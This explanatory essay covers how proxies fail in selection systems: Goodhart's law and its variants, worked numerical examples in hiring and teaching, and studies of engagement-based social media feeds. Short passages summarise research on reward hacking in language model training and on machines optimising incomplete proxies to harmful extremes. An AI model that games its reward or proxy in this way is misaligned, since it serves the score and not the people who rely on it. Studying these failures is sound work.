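*FairTargetSim* (Gala, Phillips-Brown and colleagues, 2024) presents a simulator that lets people try out such definitions. It imitates hiring software that looks for applicants who resemble an employer's "good" staff in cognitive tests. The user decides how much memory, speed, reasoning, attention and restraint should count, then chooses different weights for a second definition. For each definition, the simulator uses real people's test results to draw 100 "good" employees at random from the top 15 percent, and trains a model to find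 similar applicants. It then shows whom each model selects by sex, age, education and nationality. Gala and colleagues report that the differences are often stark. The data don't include job performance, so the simulator can't show which definition finds better workers. Its creators had not yet studied whether it changes how people build hiring systems, but they suggest doing so.

Guo and colleagues tested how people choose a target when software helps them. They asked 48 students who had taken a machine-learning course or tutorial to imagine working for a university during the pandemic. One task was to find students with mental health problems, and the other was to find students whose academic performance had fallen. Each task offered ten yes-or-no survey answers, which participants could use singly or in pairs, giving 55 possible targets. The researchers had arranged the options so that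 the more relevant answers were harder to predict. The mental health answers ranged from frequent worry about one's mental health to frequent hand-washing.

Participants could train a model on any target and immediately see the model's *sensitivity*, the share of the target group it found. Each person used two of four versions of the software. One gave no recommendations, one ranked targets by sensitivity, one ranked them by relevance, and one favoured targets that no other target beat on both. The software estimated relevance by comparing a target's wording with the goal's, and its estimates agreed with people's judgments about as well as people agreed with each other.

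Participants who saw no relevance scores chose targets that were easier to predict but less relevant. Without recommendations, they tended to start with relevant targets and drift towards ones with higher sensitivity. Guo and colleagues call this "performance bias". The participants didn't seem to notice, since they rated their final choices as moderately relevant whichever version they used.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The main comparison measured relevance with the same scores that two versions of the software had shown to participants, which gave those versions an advantage. When the researchers used the participants' own judgments of relevance instead, the gap between ranking by sensitivity and the other two rankings remained, but the gap between no recommendations and the combined ranking was no longer clear (p = 0.066). Guo and colleagues suggest that rapid testing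 encourages the drift, but all four versions trained models quickly, so the experiment can't separate the effect of speed from the effect of what was on the screen. Students may also be easier to sway than professionals who know the subject.

Choosing a less relevant target can also be sensible. Doctors would like to predict sepsis 12 hours before it begins, but a reliable warning 3 hours ahead may save more patients than an unreliable earlier one. If the participants made a mistake, it was not realising how much relevance they had given up.

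### When a proxy is good enough

Defenders of these systems can reply that every selector uses proxies. An admissions officer can't see ability, so she reads essays, and a doctor may judge need partly by how much a patient complains. But human judgment doesn't necessarily improve selection, as the hospital in Obermeyer and colleagues' study shows. Its doctors had a say in who joined the programme, and 19.2 percent of the patients who enrolled were Black. Picking patients at random from those with similar scores would have made that share 18.3 percent, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Picking those with the worst predicted health at each score level would have made it 26.9 percent.

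Whether a proxy is acceptable depends partly on its purpose. An insurer that needs to know how much money to set aside should predict cost. Jacobs and Wallach similarly note that a person's standing height is a good guide to how high to put a kitchen worktop, unless that person uses a wheelchair.

A proxy can reasonably be considered good enough for a given purpose if a better measure would change few of the selections and the people who lose out don't come mainly from one group. To check this, an organisation can apply a better measure to a random sample of candidates, including some whom the system would reject. For example, a clinic could offer blood tests to a few hundred patients, whatever their scores, and see how many it would have selected differently. It could also compare the results of groups with the same score, as Obermeyer and colleagues did. They needed no new tests because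 the hospital already had the laboratory results.

No definitive test exists for child abuse or good teaching, so the best evidence is agreement between measures with different weaknesses. Arrest records depend on where the police patrol, while victim surveys depend on what people remember and are willing to report. If both rank the same neighbourhoods highest for crime, shared error is a less likely explanation than it would be if two sets of arrest records agreed. If they disagree, the agency has learned that who gets its attention depends on which proxy it chooses.

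Even a proxy that passes all these checks may leave out something the organisation cares about. Researchers call this problem "omitted payoffs", and *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) includes it in its survey of how targets go wrong. For example, a school that measured teaching perfectly would still have to consider whether a teacher bullies her colleagues.

The checks also need repeating once people know what the system measures. When school districts began using value-added scores to decide which teachers to keep, some teachers concentrated on preparing pupils for the tests. An earlier study could have shown that test results were a fair guide to good teaching, but it would have been out of date within a few years.

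## What happens when a proxy is optimised harder

A standard example of *Goodhart's law* is teachers drilling their pupils for a test because the results decide which teachers keep their jobs. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, wrote about monetary policy in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". For instance, a central bank may notice that prices rise when the money supply does, then find that the pattern breaks down when it tries to use the money supply to control prices.

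Most people know Goodhart's law as the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern put it, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She was popularising a version by Keith Hoskin, according to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025). *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) points out that the social scientist Donald Campbell noticed the problem before Goodhart. Campbell warned that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more they will corrupt it and the more it will distort the activity they wanted to monitor.

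Some measures stay useful after they become targets, so Strathern's wording of Goodhart's law is too strong. A selector can optimise a proxy harder by taking a smaller share of the candidates, searching a larger pool or rewarding people who raise their scores. Whether this helps depends on why the proxy and the true value differ.

### Four ways a proxy fails

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together.

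*Regressional* Goodhart is the simplest form of Goodhart's law. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players by height alone. Height correlates imperfectly with skill, so the tallest candidates will usually be less exceptional as players than they are in height. Manheim and Garrabrant treat the measure as the true value plus random noise, so selecting for high scores also selects for high noise. This happens with any inexact measure. A forum post, *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, objects that such error is irrelevant to a law about things going unexpectedly wrong, but grants that its size may surprise people.

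*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection reaches candidates unlike those from whom people learned that the proxy works. A basketball team that picked the tallest pupils in a school would probably do quite well, but one that picked the tallest people in the world would have chosen Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record at 2.72 metres, who needed leg braces to walk. Manheim and Garrabrant give two possible causes. A formula may be too simple, fitting ordinary cases roughly and extreme ones badly, or the relationship between the proxy and the goal may itself change at the extremes. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern in the training of language models. High scores go with good answers early on, but become unreliable when training pushes the model towards unfamiliar kinds of answer.

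*Causal* Goodhart occurs when the selector changes something that raises the score but not the true value. Suppose an employer notices that applicants with long CVs do better at work, because experienced people have more to list. If the employer then requires four pages from everybody, the CVs get longer but the applicants are no more experienced. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example. If informative answers tend to be longer and better, a model that judges quality may learn to reward length. Selecting the answers it scores highest then produces longer answers that are no better.

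*Adversarial* Goodhart involves other people with their own goals. The EA Forum's entry on Goodhart's law describes a hypothetical university that promotes researchers by the number of papers they publish. A researcher who wants promotion can split one paper into three incomplete ones.

### When stronger selection still helps

Regressional error alone doesn't make strict selection a mistake. Suppose an employer ranks a large pool of applicants by a test. Test scores and true ability both follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between them is r. An applicant who scores p then has an expected ability of r × p, so

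mean ability of those selected = r × mean score of those selected

With r = 0.5, the results are as follows.

| Selected | Mean score | Mean ability | Correlation among those selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Top 10% | 1.76 | 0.88 | 0.23 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 1.33 | 0.18 |

The employer gets people with more ability by taking the top 1 percent than the top 10 percent. But the gap between their scores and their ability grows from 0.88 to 1.33, so an employer who takes the scores at face value will be more disappointed. An employer who knows r can correct for this by halving the scores.

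The last column shows that the test is a poor guide to who is better among the top 1 percent. An employer who used it again to choose a team leader from that group would be choosing almost at random. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this kind of outcome *benign* because the true value keeps rising, even though the measure becomes less and less informative about the people who remain.

### When stronger selection does harm

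Raising a proxy can do harm if it comes at the expense of something the proxy doesn't count. Suppose a teacher has two spare hours a week. She spends *a* hours on topics in the test and *b* hours on everything else, so *a* + *b* = 2. The first minutes on either do the most good, so let the true value of her teaching be √*a* + √*b*. The test measures only √*a*. The table compares five equally able teachers who divide their time differently.

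| Hours on tested topics (a) | Hours on the rest (b) | Test result (√a) | True value (√a + √b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 1.41 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.71 | 1.93 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.00 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.22 | 1.93 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

If a teacher who divides her time evenly between tested and untested topics starts to maximize her test result, she raises it from 1 to 1.41 but lowers the true value of her teaching from 2 to 1.41. A teacher who had ignored the test would at first improve her teaching by paying attention to it. Once she spends more than an hour on tested topics, each further minute there adds less value than it would on untested topics.

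The same thing happens if the teachers never change and the school district only chooses among them. Picking one of the five at random gives a mean true value of 1.74. Dropping the teacher with the worst test result and picking at random from the other four raises it to 1.82. Picking at random from the top two lowers it to 1.67, and taking the top one lowers it to 1.41.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a theorem about cases like this. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but a machine maximizes a proxy that counts only some of them. Resources are limited, so the machine eventually has to reduce one attribute to increase another. If it settles on a final state, every attribute that the proxy omits will have fallen to its lowest possible level, which is zero for b in the teacher's case.

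That may be tolerable, as it is for the teacher's pupils, who still learn the tested topics. The theorem's stronger result is that the person can end up as badly off as you like, and it needs two further conditions:

- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. People can't compensate for an unlimited loss of one thing with more of another.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. The teacher's b can't go below zero, which limits the damage, but a system that ignored patients' safety could do much worse than provide none of some benefit.

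The theorem also assumes that the machine optimises the proxy to its limit and that nobody changes the proxy along the way. Optimising the proxy may do good before it reaches that limit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a system that ranks online posts using a proxy that counts two of the four things its designers care about. As the system optimises the proxy, the total of all four rises at first and then falls, whichever two the proxy counts.

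Many real proxies give every attribute some weight but get the weights wrong. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) report that Neth criticised the theorem for leaving out such proxies. They find a condition under which a proxy that responds to every attribute can still lead to disaster. In a simpler model, they show that an error about one option can be enough to cause one. A machine controls two railway switches, which it can set in four ways, and one setting makes two trains crash. The proxy values the other three settings correctly but gives the crash the highest value, so the machine chooses it.

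This proves that such a proxy can exist, but it doesn't show how common such proxies are. The danger is also smaller for a system that selects many candidates. If a hospital fills a hundred places by ranking patients on a score that is badly wrong about one of them, it wastes one place.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The first is for the machine to leave the omitted attributes unchanged, so that any gain on the proxy is a real gain. But somebody would have to identify all those attributes, and there are probably many. The second is to keep changing the proxy so that it always counts whatever would currently do the most good for the resources it uses. The district would stop rewarding work on tested topics once teachers spent an hour on them. In the model, this improves the outcome at each step, provided that the machine moves slowly enough for people to update the proxy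 and doesn't sacrifice anything without a gain elsewhere. Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state.

The difficulty is that the person in the model can see the whole state of the world, including what the proxy leaves out. A school district that could see how well its teachers taught untested topics would hardly need the test.

### A few large errors

Strict selection can also backfire when nobody is trading one thing for another, if a few candidates have very large errors in their scores. Suppose 1,000 applicants have abilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. The score is exactly right for 990 of them, but a data error has added 1 to the scores of the other ten, who are a random mixture of strong and weak applicants. Those ten take the top ten places, even though the correlation between score and ability across the whole pool is about 0.95.

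| Share selected | Mean ability |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.50 |
| Top 20% | 0.88 |
| Top 10% | 0.91 |
| Top 5% | 0.88 |
| Top 2% | 0.75 |
| Top 1% | 0.50 |

An employer who takes the top 1 percent does no better than one who holds a lottery.

An error is *heavy-tailed* if extreme values are much more common than on a bell curve. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, found the same rise and fall when the true value is spread evenly and the error follows a power law, a common heavy-tailed pattern. They call Goodhart's law *strong* when harder selection does harm and *weak* when it merely stops helping. Their results suggest that, with heavy-tailed error, selecting fewer than the top 14 percent can be counterproductive even if the proxy's correlation with the true value is 0.99. In the bell-curve example, the top 1 percent were better than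 the top 10 percent with a correlation of only 0.5. A high correlation across the whole pool is therefore poor evidence that strict selection is safe.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a more general version. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually brings the mean true value of those selected back to the mean for the whole pool. If the error has a light enough tail and the true value has no upper limit, the mean keeps rising as the threshold rises. El-Mhamdi and Hoang found that a proxy works very well at the top if the true value has a heavier tail than the error. A scout looking for one extraordinary musician among thousands of ordinary ones may be in this position.

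Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two programs that score text for training language models. Most of the scores appeared light-tailed, though one program's scores for random text were ambiguous. They warn that the error and the true value are probably not independent in practice, which can make things worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the worst candidates are the most prone to huge errors, so harder selection makes the result worse without limit. Job applications may sometimes be like this, because an applicant who invents a whole career will outscore one who rounds up a grade, and may well be the least able person in the pool.

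### Gaming the measure, and coming to believe in it

The small firm with two sales jobs predicted each applicant's sales from a test mark and the distance to the office, and chose A and B. Suppose C pays for a course that raises her mark from 6 to 8 without making her better at selling. Her predicted sales rise from $148,000 to $188,000, and she takes B's job. If the original predictions were right, the firm loses $28,000 in first-year sales.

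If all five applicants took the course and gained two marks, up to the maximum of ten, the firm would choose A and B again. Gaming does the most damage to a selection when only some candidates can afford it or are willing to do it. When everyone does it, the firm may still choose the same people, but all the applicants have paid for a useless course.

Manheim and Garrabrant call it a *cobra effect* when the reward itself makes people change what the measure was tracking. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. A selection system can have this effect without paying anyone, because a place on a course or a job is enough of a reward.

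The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a deeper change, which he calls *value capture*. A person with rich or still-developing values enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, often a number, and the simplified version takes over. For example, a student may arrive at university wanting to understand history and leave caring mainly about her grade average. Unlike C, who took the sales course and knows that her mark overstates her ability, the student no longer notices that her grades and her understanding are different things.

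Nguyen's objection applies even when the number is accurate. An institution needs a measure that is easy to compare across thousands of people, and someone who adopts it as her own goal stops fitting her values to her own life. His book *The Score* (2026) contrasts such measures with the scores in games. People playing a board game care about points only until the game ends, but a student can't so easily stop caring about a grade average that employers will ask about.

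Value capture isn't always bad, since someone who starts counting her steps may discover that she likes walking. We also can't tell from Nguyen's argument how often it happens. But it is a problem for anyone who judges a selection by whether people are happy with the results. If the university that admits students by expected donations keeps doing so for thirty years, its staff and students may come to admire big donors above everyone else. A survey would then show wide support for the donation rule, much of it produced by the rule itself.

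### When a proxy stays useful

A proxy can remain useful under heavy optimisation if the easiest way to raise it is to improve the quality it stands for. A swimming pool that hires lifeguards by timing them over 200 metres can safely publish the rule, because candidates who practise for the test become faster swimmers. They may neglect first aid, though, so the pool should test that as well.

Combining proxies also helps if their errors are unrelated. Suppose the employer in the bell-curve example gives applicants two tests, each with a correlation of 0.5 with ability, and averages the scores. The average has a correlation of 0.63 with ability, and the mean ability of the top 10 percent rises from 0.88 to 1.11. Two tests that leave out the same thing would not bring this improvement.

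A selector may instead add another measure as a constraint, such as a rule that a lender must approve the same share of applicants from each group. Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022), in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?*, argue that fairness measures are particularly vulnerable to Goodhart's law when used as constraints. A lender could meet the rule by approving people who will probably default. The approval rates would then be equal, but some of the people the rule was meant to help would have debts they couldn't repay.

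Another approach is to select less strictly. Cross and colleagues recommend designs such as the *quantilizer*, which picks at random from a top fraction instead of always taking the highest score. The district did this when it picked at random from its top four teachers, and it did better than by taking the top one. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about very capable machines with a fixed objective. In their model, random behaviour is safe and unlimited competence is disastrous, but limiting the machine's abilities by the right amount produces good results.

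How selective an employer should be depends on the kind of error in the scores. With bell-curve errors, an employer who moves from the top 1 percent to the top 10 percent gets weaker staff. In the pool with the data error, the same move raises mean ability from 0.50 to 0.91. To tell which kind of error they have, selectors need to examine the highest-scoring candidates closely, because large errors collect there. A random sample of 50 applicants from the pool of 1,000 would miss all ten faulty scores about 60 percent of the time, while careful interviews with the top ten would show that many of them were not nearly as good as their scores.

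## What feeds learn from clicks, and what users say they want

A social media feed selects strictly, many times a day. Nora, an invented user, looks at about 30 posts in one session, out of thousands the platform could show her. If the platform's scores for a few posts are badly wrong, those posts may well be the ones at the top.

The platform can't ask Nora about every post, so it relies on *engagement*, which means recorded behaviour such as clicks, replies, shares and viewing time.

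### How a feed ranks posts

For each post, a model predicts the probability that Nora will take each of several actions. The platform multiplies each probability by a weight, which sets how much that action counts, and adds the results:

score = w(like) × p(like) + w(reply) × p(reply) + w(share) × p(share) + …

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, describe the feed algorithm that Twitter (now X) was using in April 2023. It predicted ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting, replying, watching a video and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes.

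Suppose the platform is choosing between a cousin's wedding photos and a politician's insult to the party Nora votes for. A like has a weight of 1, and the platform hasn't yet decided what weight to give a reply.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if a reply counts 5 | Score if a reply counts 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wedding photos | 30% | 1% | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Insult | 2% | 5% | 0.27 | 0.52 |

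The order changes when the weight on a reply passes 7. A better model would estimate Nora's chance of replying more accurately, but the platform would still have to decide how much a reply is worth.

### From "she clicked" to "she values it"

Economists use the term *revealed preferences* for what people's choices suggest they want. A platform that ranks by engagement assumes, roughly, that people choose to spend time on things they want. It therefore treats Nora's reply to the insult as evidence that she wanted to see it and will want to see more posts like it.

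This reasoning has some merit. Behaviour is easy to record and covers every post Nora sees. It also takes time that she could have spent on something else, whereas she can tick any box in a survey without giving anything up.

But she may have replied because the post made her angry. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) describes an interview with a participant who had once liked a post about a conspiracy theory and then got a flood of similar posts they didn't want. And even when Nora wants to keep watching, she may later wish she had stopped.

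*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model of users whose choices in the moment are inconsistent with what they actually want. The platform in the model tries to make its users better off, but it can observe only their engagement.

A simpler example with invented numbers shows what can go wrong. Nora gives up one unit of value for each minute she spends on the app, because she would otherwise be reading or asleep. Her feed has ten minutes of friends' posts, which are worth three units a minute to her. The rest is worth nothing to her, but she keeps scrolling until the impulse fades. She gains a net 10 × (3 − 1) = 20 units from her friends' posts, then loses one unit for each minute she keeps scrolling.

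| Minutes of impulsive scrolling | Total minutes on the app | Net value to Nora |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 19 | 29 | 1 |
| 21 | 0, because she deletes the app | 0 |

As the platform makes its videos harder to leave, its tests show steady improvement until Nora quits altogether. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan's model also produces long sessions that do users little good, and rising engagement that ends with users going "cold turkey".

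More engagement isn't always bad for users. Starting from the second row, suppose the platform finds Nora five more minutes of friends' posts. She stays for 25 minutes and gains 20 units. If the platform instead makes the videos more gripping, so that she scrolls impulsively for 15 minutes, she also stays for 25 minutes but gains only 5 units. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan show that the effect on users depends on which kind of change the platform makes to the content, and the platform can't tell from the number of minutes which kind it has made.

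Some researchers look at whether users come back, because returning is more likely to be a considered decision than watching one more video. The platform could use this to detect the case in the last row of the table, but not to tell the other rows apart, since Nora would come back whether she got one unit of value or twenty.

Nobody can directly record Nora's *reflective preferences*, the idealised preferences that some philosophers appeal to. Her *stated preferences*, what she says she wants when asked, may be closer to them than her clicks are, but they are also a proxy.

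### Do users want the posts that engagement ranking picks?

People's feeds might contain a lot of angry posts because the algorithm put them there or because users chose to follow angry accounts. To distinguish these causes, Milli and colleagues compared two selections of tweets for the same person. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American Twitter users, whose browsers collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. Participants then rated all the tweets, mixed together in random order.

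The tweets selected by the algorithm expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations. On a bell curve, that is the distance from the middle to about the 68th percentile. The tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations each, and they left readers feeling worse about those opponents. The pattern was similar when the language model GPT-4, rather than the readers, judged the tweets' content.

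The participants also said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. They slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they preferred those from a list sorted by time, by 0.18. So the audit supports the criticism that the algorithm picked angrier and less welcome political tweets than sorting by time did, but not the broader claim that engagement ranking gives people a feed they dislike.

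Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, using people's values instead of their opinions of particular posts. They asked 715 American X users to complete psychologist Shalom Schwartz's questionnaire about 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism. They then compared the values expressed in each user's "For You" feed, which the algorithm selects, with those in the "Following" feed. According to Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage*, the algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with a user's values than posts that matched them.

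The researchers attribute the mismatch to how X's algorithm weights interactions. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* reports that only 6.8 percent of the interactions were replies, but people tended to reply to posts that clashed with their values. In Fast Company Middle East, the researchers write that the algorithm treats those rare replies as a much stronger signal than the many likes. In the example above, this is like giving a reply a weight of 10 and showing Nora the insult. The mismatch was more than four times greater for Democrats, apparently because they objected more than Republicans did to the posts they replied to.

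People may want to see posts that clash with their values. A pacifist, for example, may want to read what generals are saying about a war. Epstein and colleagues measured how closely posts matched people's values, whereas Milli and colleagues asked whether people wanted the posts, and found only a small difference overall in the algorithm's favour.

A feed sorted by time isn't a neutral comparison either, because the algorithm influences whom people follow. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching to the algorithm increased engagement and moved political opinions in a conservative direction. Switching it off didn't reverse the change, according to a summary of the paper, because users had started following conservative activists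 and kept seeing their posts. A survey of users' preferences after those seven weeks would have recorded tastes that the feed had helped to form.

### What young adults chose for someone else

Kim and colleagues compared what people aged 19 to 24 engaged with and what they said they wanted. Participants had one minute to scroll through eight news posts and react naturally. They then divided ten coins among eight similar posts based on how much of each type they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources, but did not engage with them more.

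Of the 38 people who took this test, 34 engaged with a type of low-quality news to which they had given one coin or none. Ten coins spread over eight posts is an average of 1.25 each, so giving one coin isn't much of a rejection. The researchers dropped the other four people, who showed no such gap between coins and engagement, because the study was about how people explain the gap, not how common it is.

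Twenty participants then built feeds for invented people, such as a young liberal activist or a young conservative, from a set of 15 posts. Kim and colleagues compared these feeds with one that ranked the posts by public engagement. The participants' feeds drew on more trustworthy sources and resembled the engagement feed less than randomly ordered posts did.

Building a feed for somebody else made it easier for participants to be candid, since they weren't defending their own habits. But it may also have encouraged them to choose what they thought a person ought to read. A student who gives the young conservative a careful fact-check might still scroll past it in her own feed.

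### Letting users weight values instead of clicks

Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, replaced the predicted clicks in the formula with Schwartz's 19 values. The language model GPT-4o scored each post from 0 to 6 for how strongly it expressed each value, and each user gave each value a weight between −1 and 1. A post's total score is again a weighted sum, with its score for each value multiplied by the user's weight for that value. If a user sets tradition at 1 and personal security at 0.25, a post that expresses only personal security must express it four times as strongly to rank equally with one that expresses only tradition.

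In the first experiment, 141 X users saw two versions of their own feed side by side. One put the posts that best expressed a value they held strongly at the top, and the other kept X's order. Users correctly identified the reordered feed in 76 percent of trials, compared with 50 percent expected from guessing. They were right every time when the value was preserving nature, but no better than chance when it was avoiding upsetting other people. A second experiment let 250 people adjust the weights of different values with sliders. The resulting order was almost unrelated to X's (average Kendall's tau of 0.06). People found a feed harder to recognise when it combined several values.

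These experiments show that such controls have a visible effect, but the researchers mainly measured whether people could recognise the new feed, so the results don't show that anyone was better off with it. The posts came from the "For You" feed, so X's engagement ranking had already selected them.

### A feed that felt insightful and misled its readers

The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* describes an experiment, led by Jason Burton, that tested how different rankings affect what people believe. 500 Americans, half liberal and half conservative, voted on 72 short posts arguing about six topics. Another 1,000 people then gave their views on the topics, read feeds of three posts and gave their views again.

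The researchers assigned each reader to one of five ways of choosing the posts:

- at random
- by total engagement
- by approval from the reader's own political side, which they called personalised engagement
- by approval from both sides, known as *bridging*
- by how much a post was likely to improve the accuracy of the group's beliefs

Personalised engagement produced the most polarised and least accurate beliefs of the five, but readers rated the posts it selected as more insightful. Bridging brought liberals and conservatives closer on some topics, and accuracy-based ranking made factual judgments more accurate than random or engagement-based ranking did.

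Reading three posts in one sitting is a poor imitation of using a platform for months, and approval by one's political side is cruder than a prediction of what one person will click. The ratings are still a problem for anyone who wants to replace clicks with users' opinions. A platform that asked these readers which feed was most insightful, and then showed them more of it, would have chosen the feed that misled them most.

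### Five rankings over six months

A much longer experiment compared several alternative rankings on three platforms at once. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, recruited 9,386 American adults who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a computer. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension intercepted the posts that each platform sent and changed them before the user saw them. Participants didn't know which ranking they had. A control group kept the platform's own order, and five other groups each got a different *ranker*:

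- *Uprank Bridging* moved up posts and comments that expressed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* also moved down insults, attacks and moral outrage.
- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced some political posts with surprising ones, such as a prominent conservative supporting a Democrat.
- *Diverse Approval* replaced political and social posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to find valuable.
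- *Add News* inserted stories from 95 reliable outlets of varied politics, matched to the user's interests.

The rankers used their own proxies. The researchers had to drop a program for detecting nuance because it mostly picked out long comments.

The main outcome was *affective polarisation*, or how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. The table shows changes compared with the control group, with polarisation and experience in standard deviations and time in minutes a day. A dagger marks results that would occur less than 5 percent of the time if the ranker had no effect.

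| Ranker | Polarisation | Reported experience | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042† | −0.016 | −0.37† | +0.48† | −0.22† |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064† | −0.46† | +0.36† | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51† | +0.01 |
| Add News | −0.044† | −0.068† | −0.38† | +0.19 | −0.04 |
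| All five together | −0.027† | −0.038† | −0.37† | +0.32† | −0.20† |

Polarisation fell slightly. On a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), people rated their own party about 40 points above the other, and the rankers reduced this gap by about 1.5 points. Stray and colleagues point out that the gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year in the United States, so the reduction would reverse two and a half years of growth. On its own, the reduction is not statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The result in the table is significant because it also includes how comfortable people are with having friends in each party.

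The experience column combines questions about whether people had made meaningful connections, learned something useful, or seen things that affected them badly or seemed bad for the world. Reported experience got worse overall, and the evidence for this is stronger than the evidence that polarisation fell. The drop in experience is about 3.2 times its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, compared with about 2.3 times for the drop in polarisation. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team suggests in *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* that news about the other party may be depressing, and admits that it never properly tested the rankers on users beforehand.

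The researchers found no significant effect on well-being, knowledge of the news (even with *Add News*), empathy with the other party, support for political violence, or beliefs about the other party's support for it. They reported a small rise in general trust.

The time figures in the bottom row may contain a mistake. The five rankers' effects on time spent on X average +0.13 minutes, well below the +0.32 in that row, and the preprint gives almost exactly the same time figures for all five rankers as for the two bridging ones alone. However, a pooled estimate need not equal a simple average. The separate results still support the researchers' point that a less divisive ranking doesn't have to reduce the time people spend on a platform. *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* added nearly half a minute a day on X, where people averaged about three minutes, and had little effect on the total across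 the three platforms.

Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform adopted such a ranker, because the extension couldn't change feeds on phones and because writers would adapt to what it ranked highly. That is plausible but untested. Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram, including one that brought back chronological feeds, found no effect on polarisation.

### Are stated preferences a better standard?

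Milli and colleagues simulated an alternative feed by taking the roughly 20 tweets that each participant had rated and keeping the ten that the participant most wanted to see. This feed was happier, less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but it was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. It also contained less hostility towards the reader's own side than Twitter's feed, and about as much towards the other side.

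This is the usual worry about echo chambers. The feeds that Kim and colleagues' participants built seem to contradict it, since they mixed political views about as much as the engagement feed did. Both results may be right, because the researchers asked different questions. Nora could say yes to ten posts from her own side and still object to a feed made up of nothing else, but she can't say so in a survey about single posts. The choice of posts also matters. Kim and colleagues supplied a balanced set, while Twitter had picked about half of Milli and colleagues' tweets for engagement, and there may have been few polite tweets from the other side.

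Stated preferences can also fail to fully determine how tweets should be ranked. The participants could answer only yes, no or indifferent, so many tweets tied, and Milli and colleagues broke the ties at random. When they instead put the less hostile of the tied tweets first, readers saw far less hostility but no more tweets from their own side. In Phillips-Brown's terms, another value complemented the users' preferences where those didn't determine the ranking.

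People may also answer surveys dishonestly. A man who says he wants foreign news but reads about celebrities every night may be giving the answer he thinks is respectable. His clicks might also show an interest he would be embarrassed to mention, such as how to stop drinking. A platform that ignored his clicks would serve him worse, but if he also clicked on every beer advertisement, a platform that trusted his clicks completely could show him more of them.

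Combining behaviour with stated preferences looks more promising than choosing between them. Milli and colleagues describe a method that uses passive behaviour, such as viewing time, only to the extent that it predicts what people say they want. This also helps because few users answer surveys and nobody can rate every post. But if people say they want a feed that misinforms them, as the readers in Burton's experiment might have, the method will still favour that feed.

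### Did the users ask to be less polarised?

Someone had to decide to aim for less polarisation. Three of the rankers came from the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, where a panel of academics judged the entries. The research team chose the two bridging rankers itself, with some funding from Google Jigsaw, whose software those rankers use. The participants agreed to take part in an experiment but didn't choose its goal.

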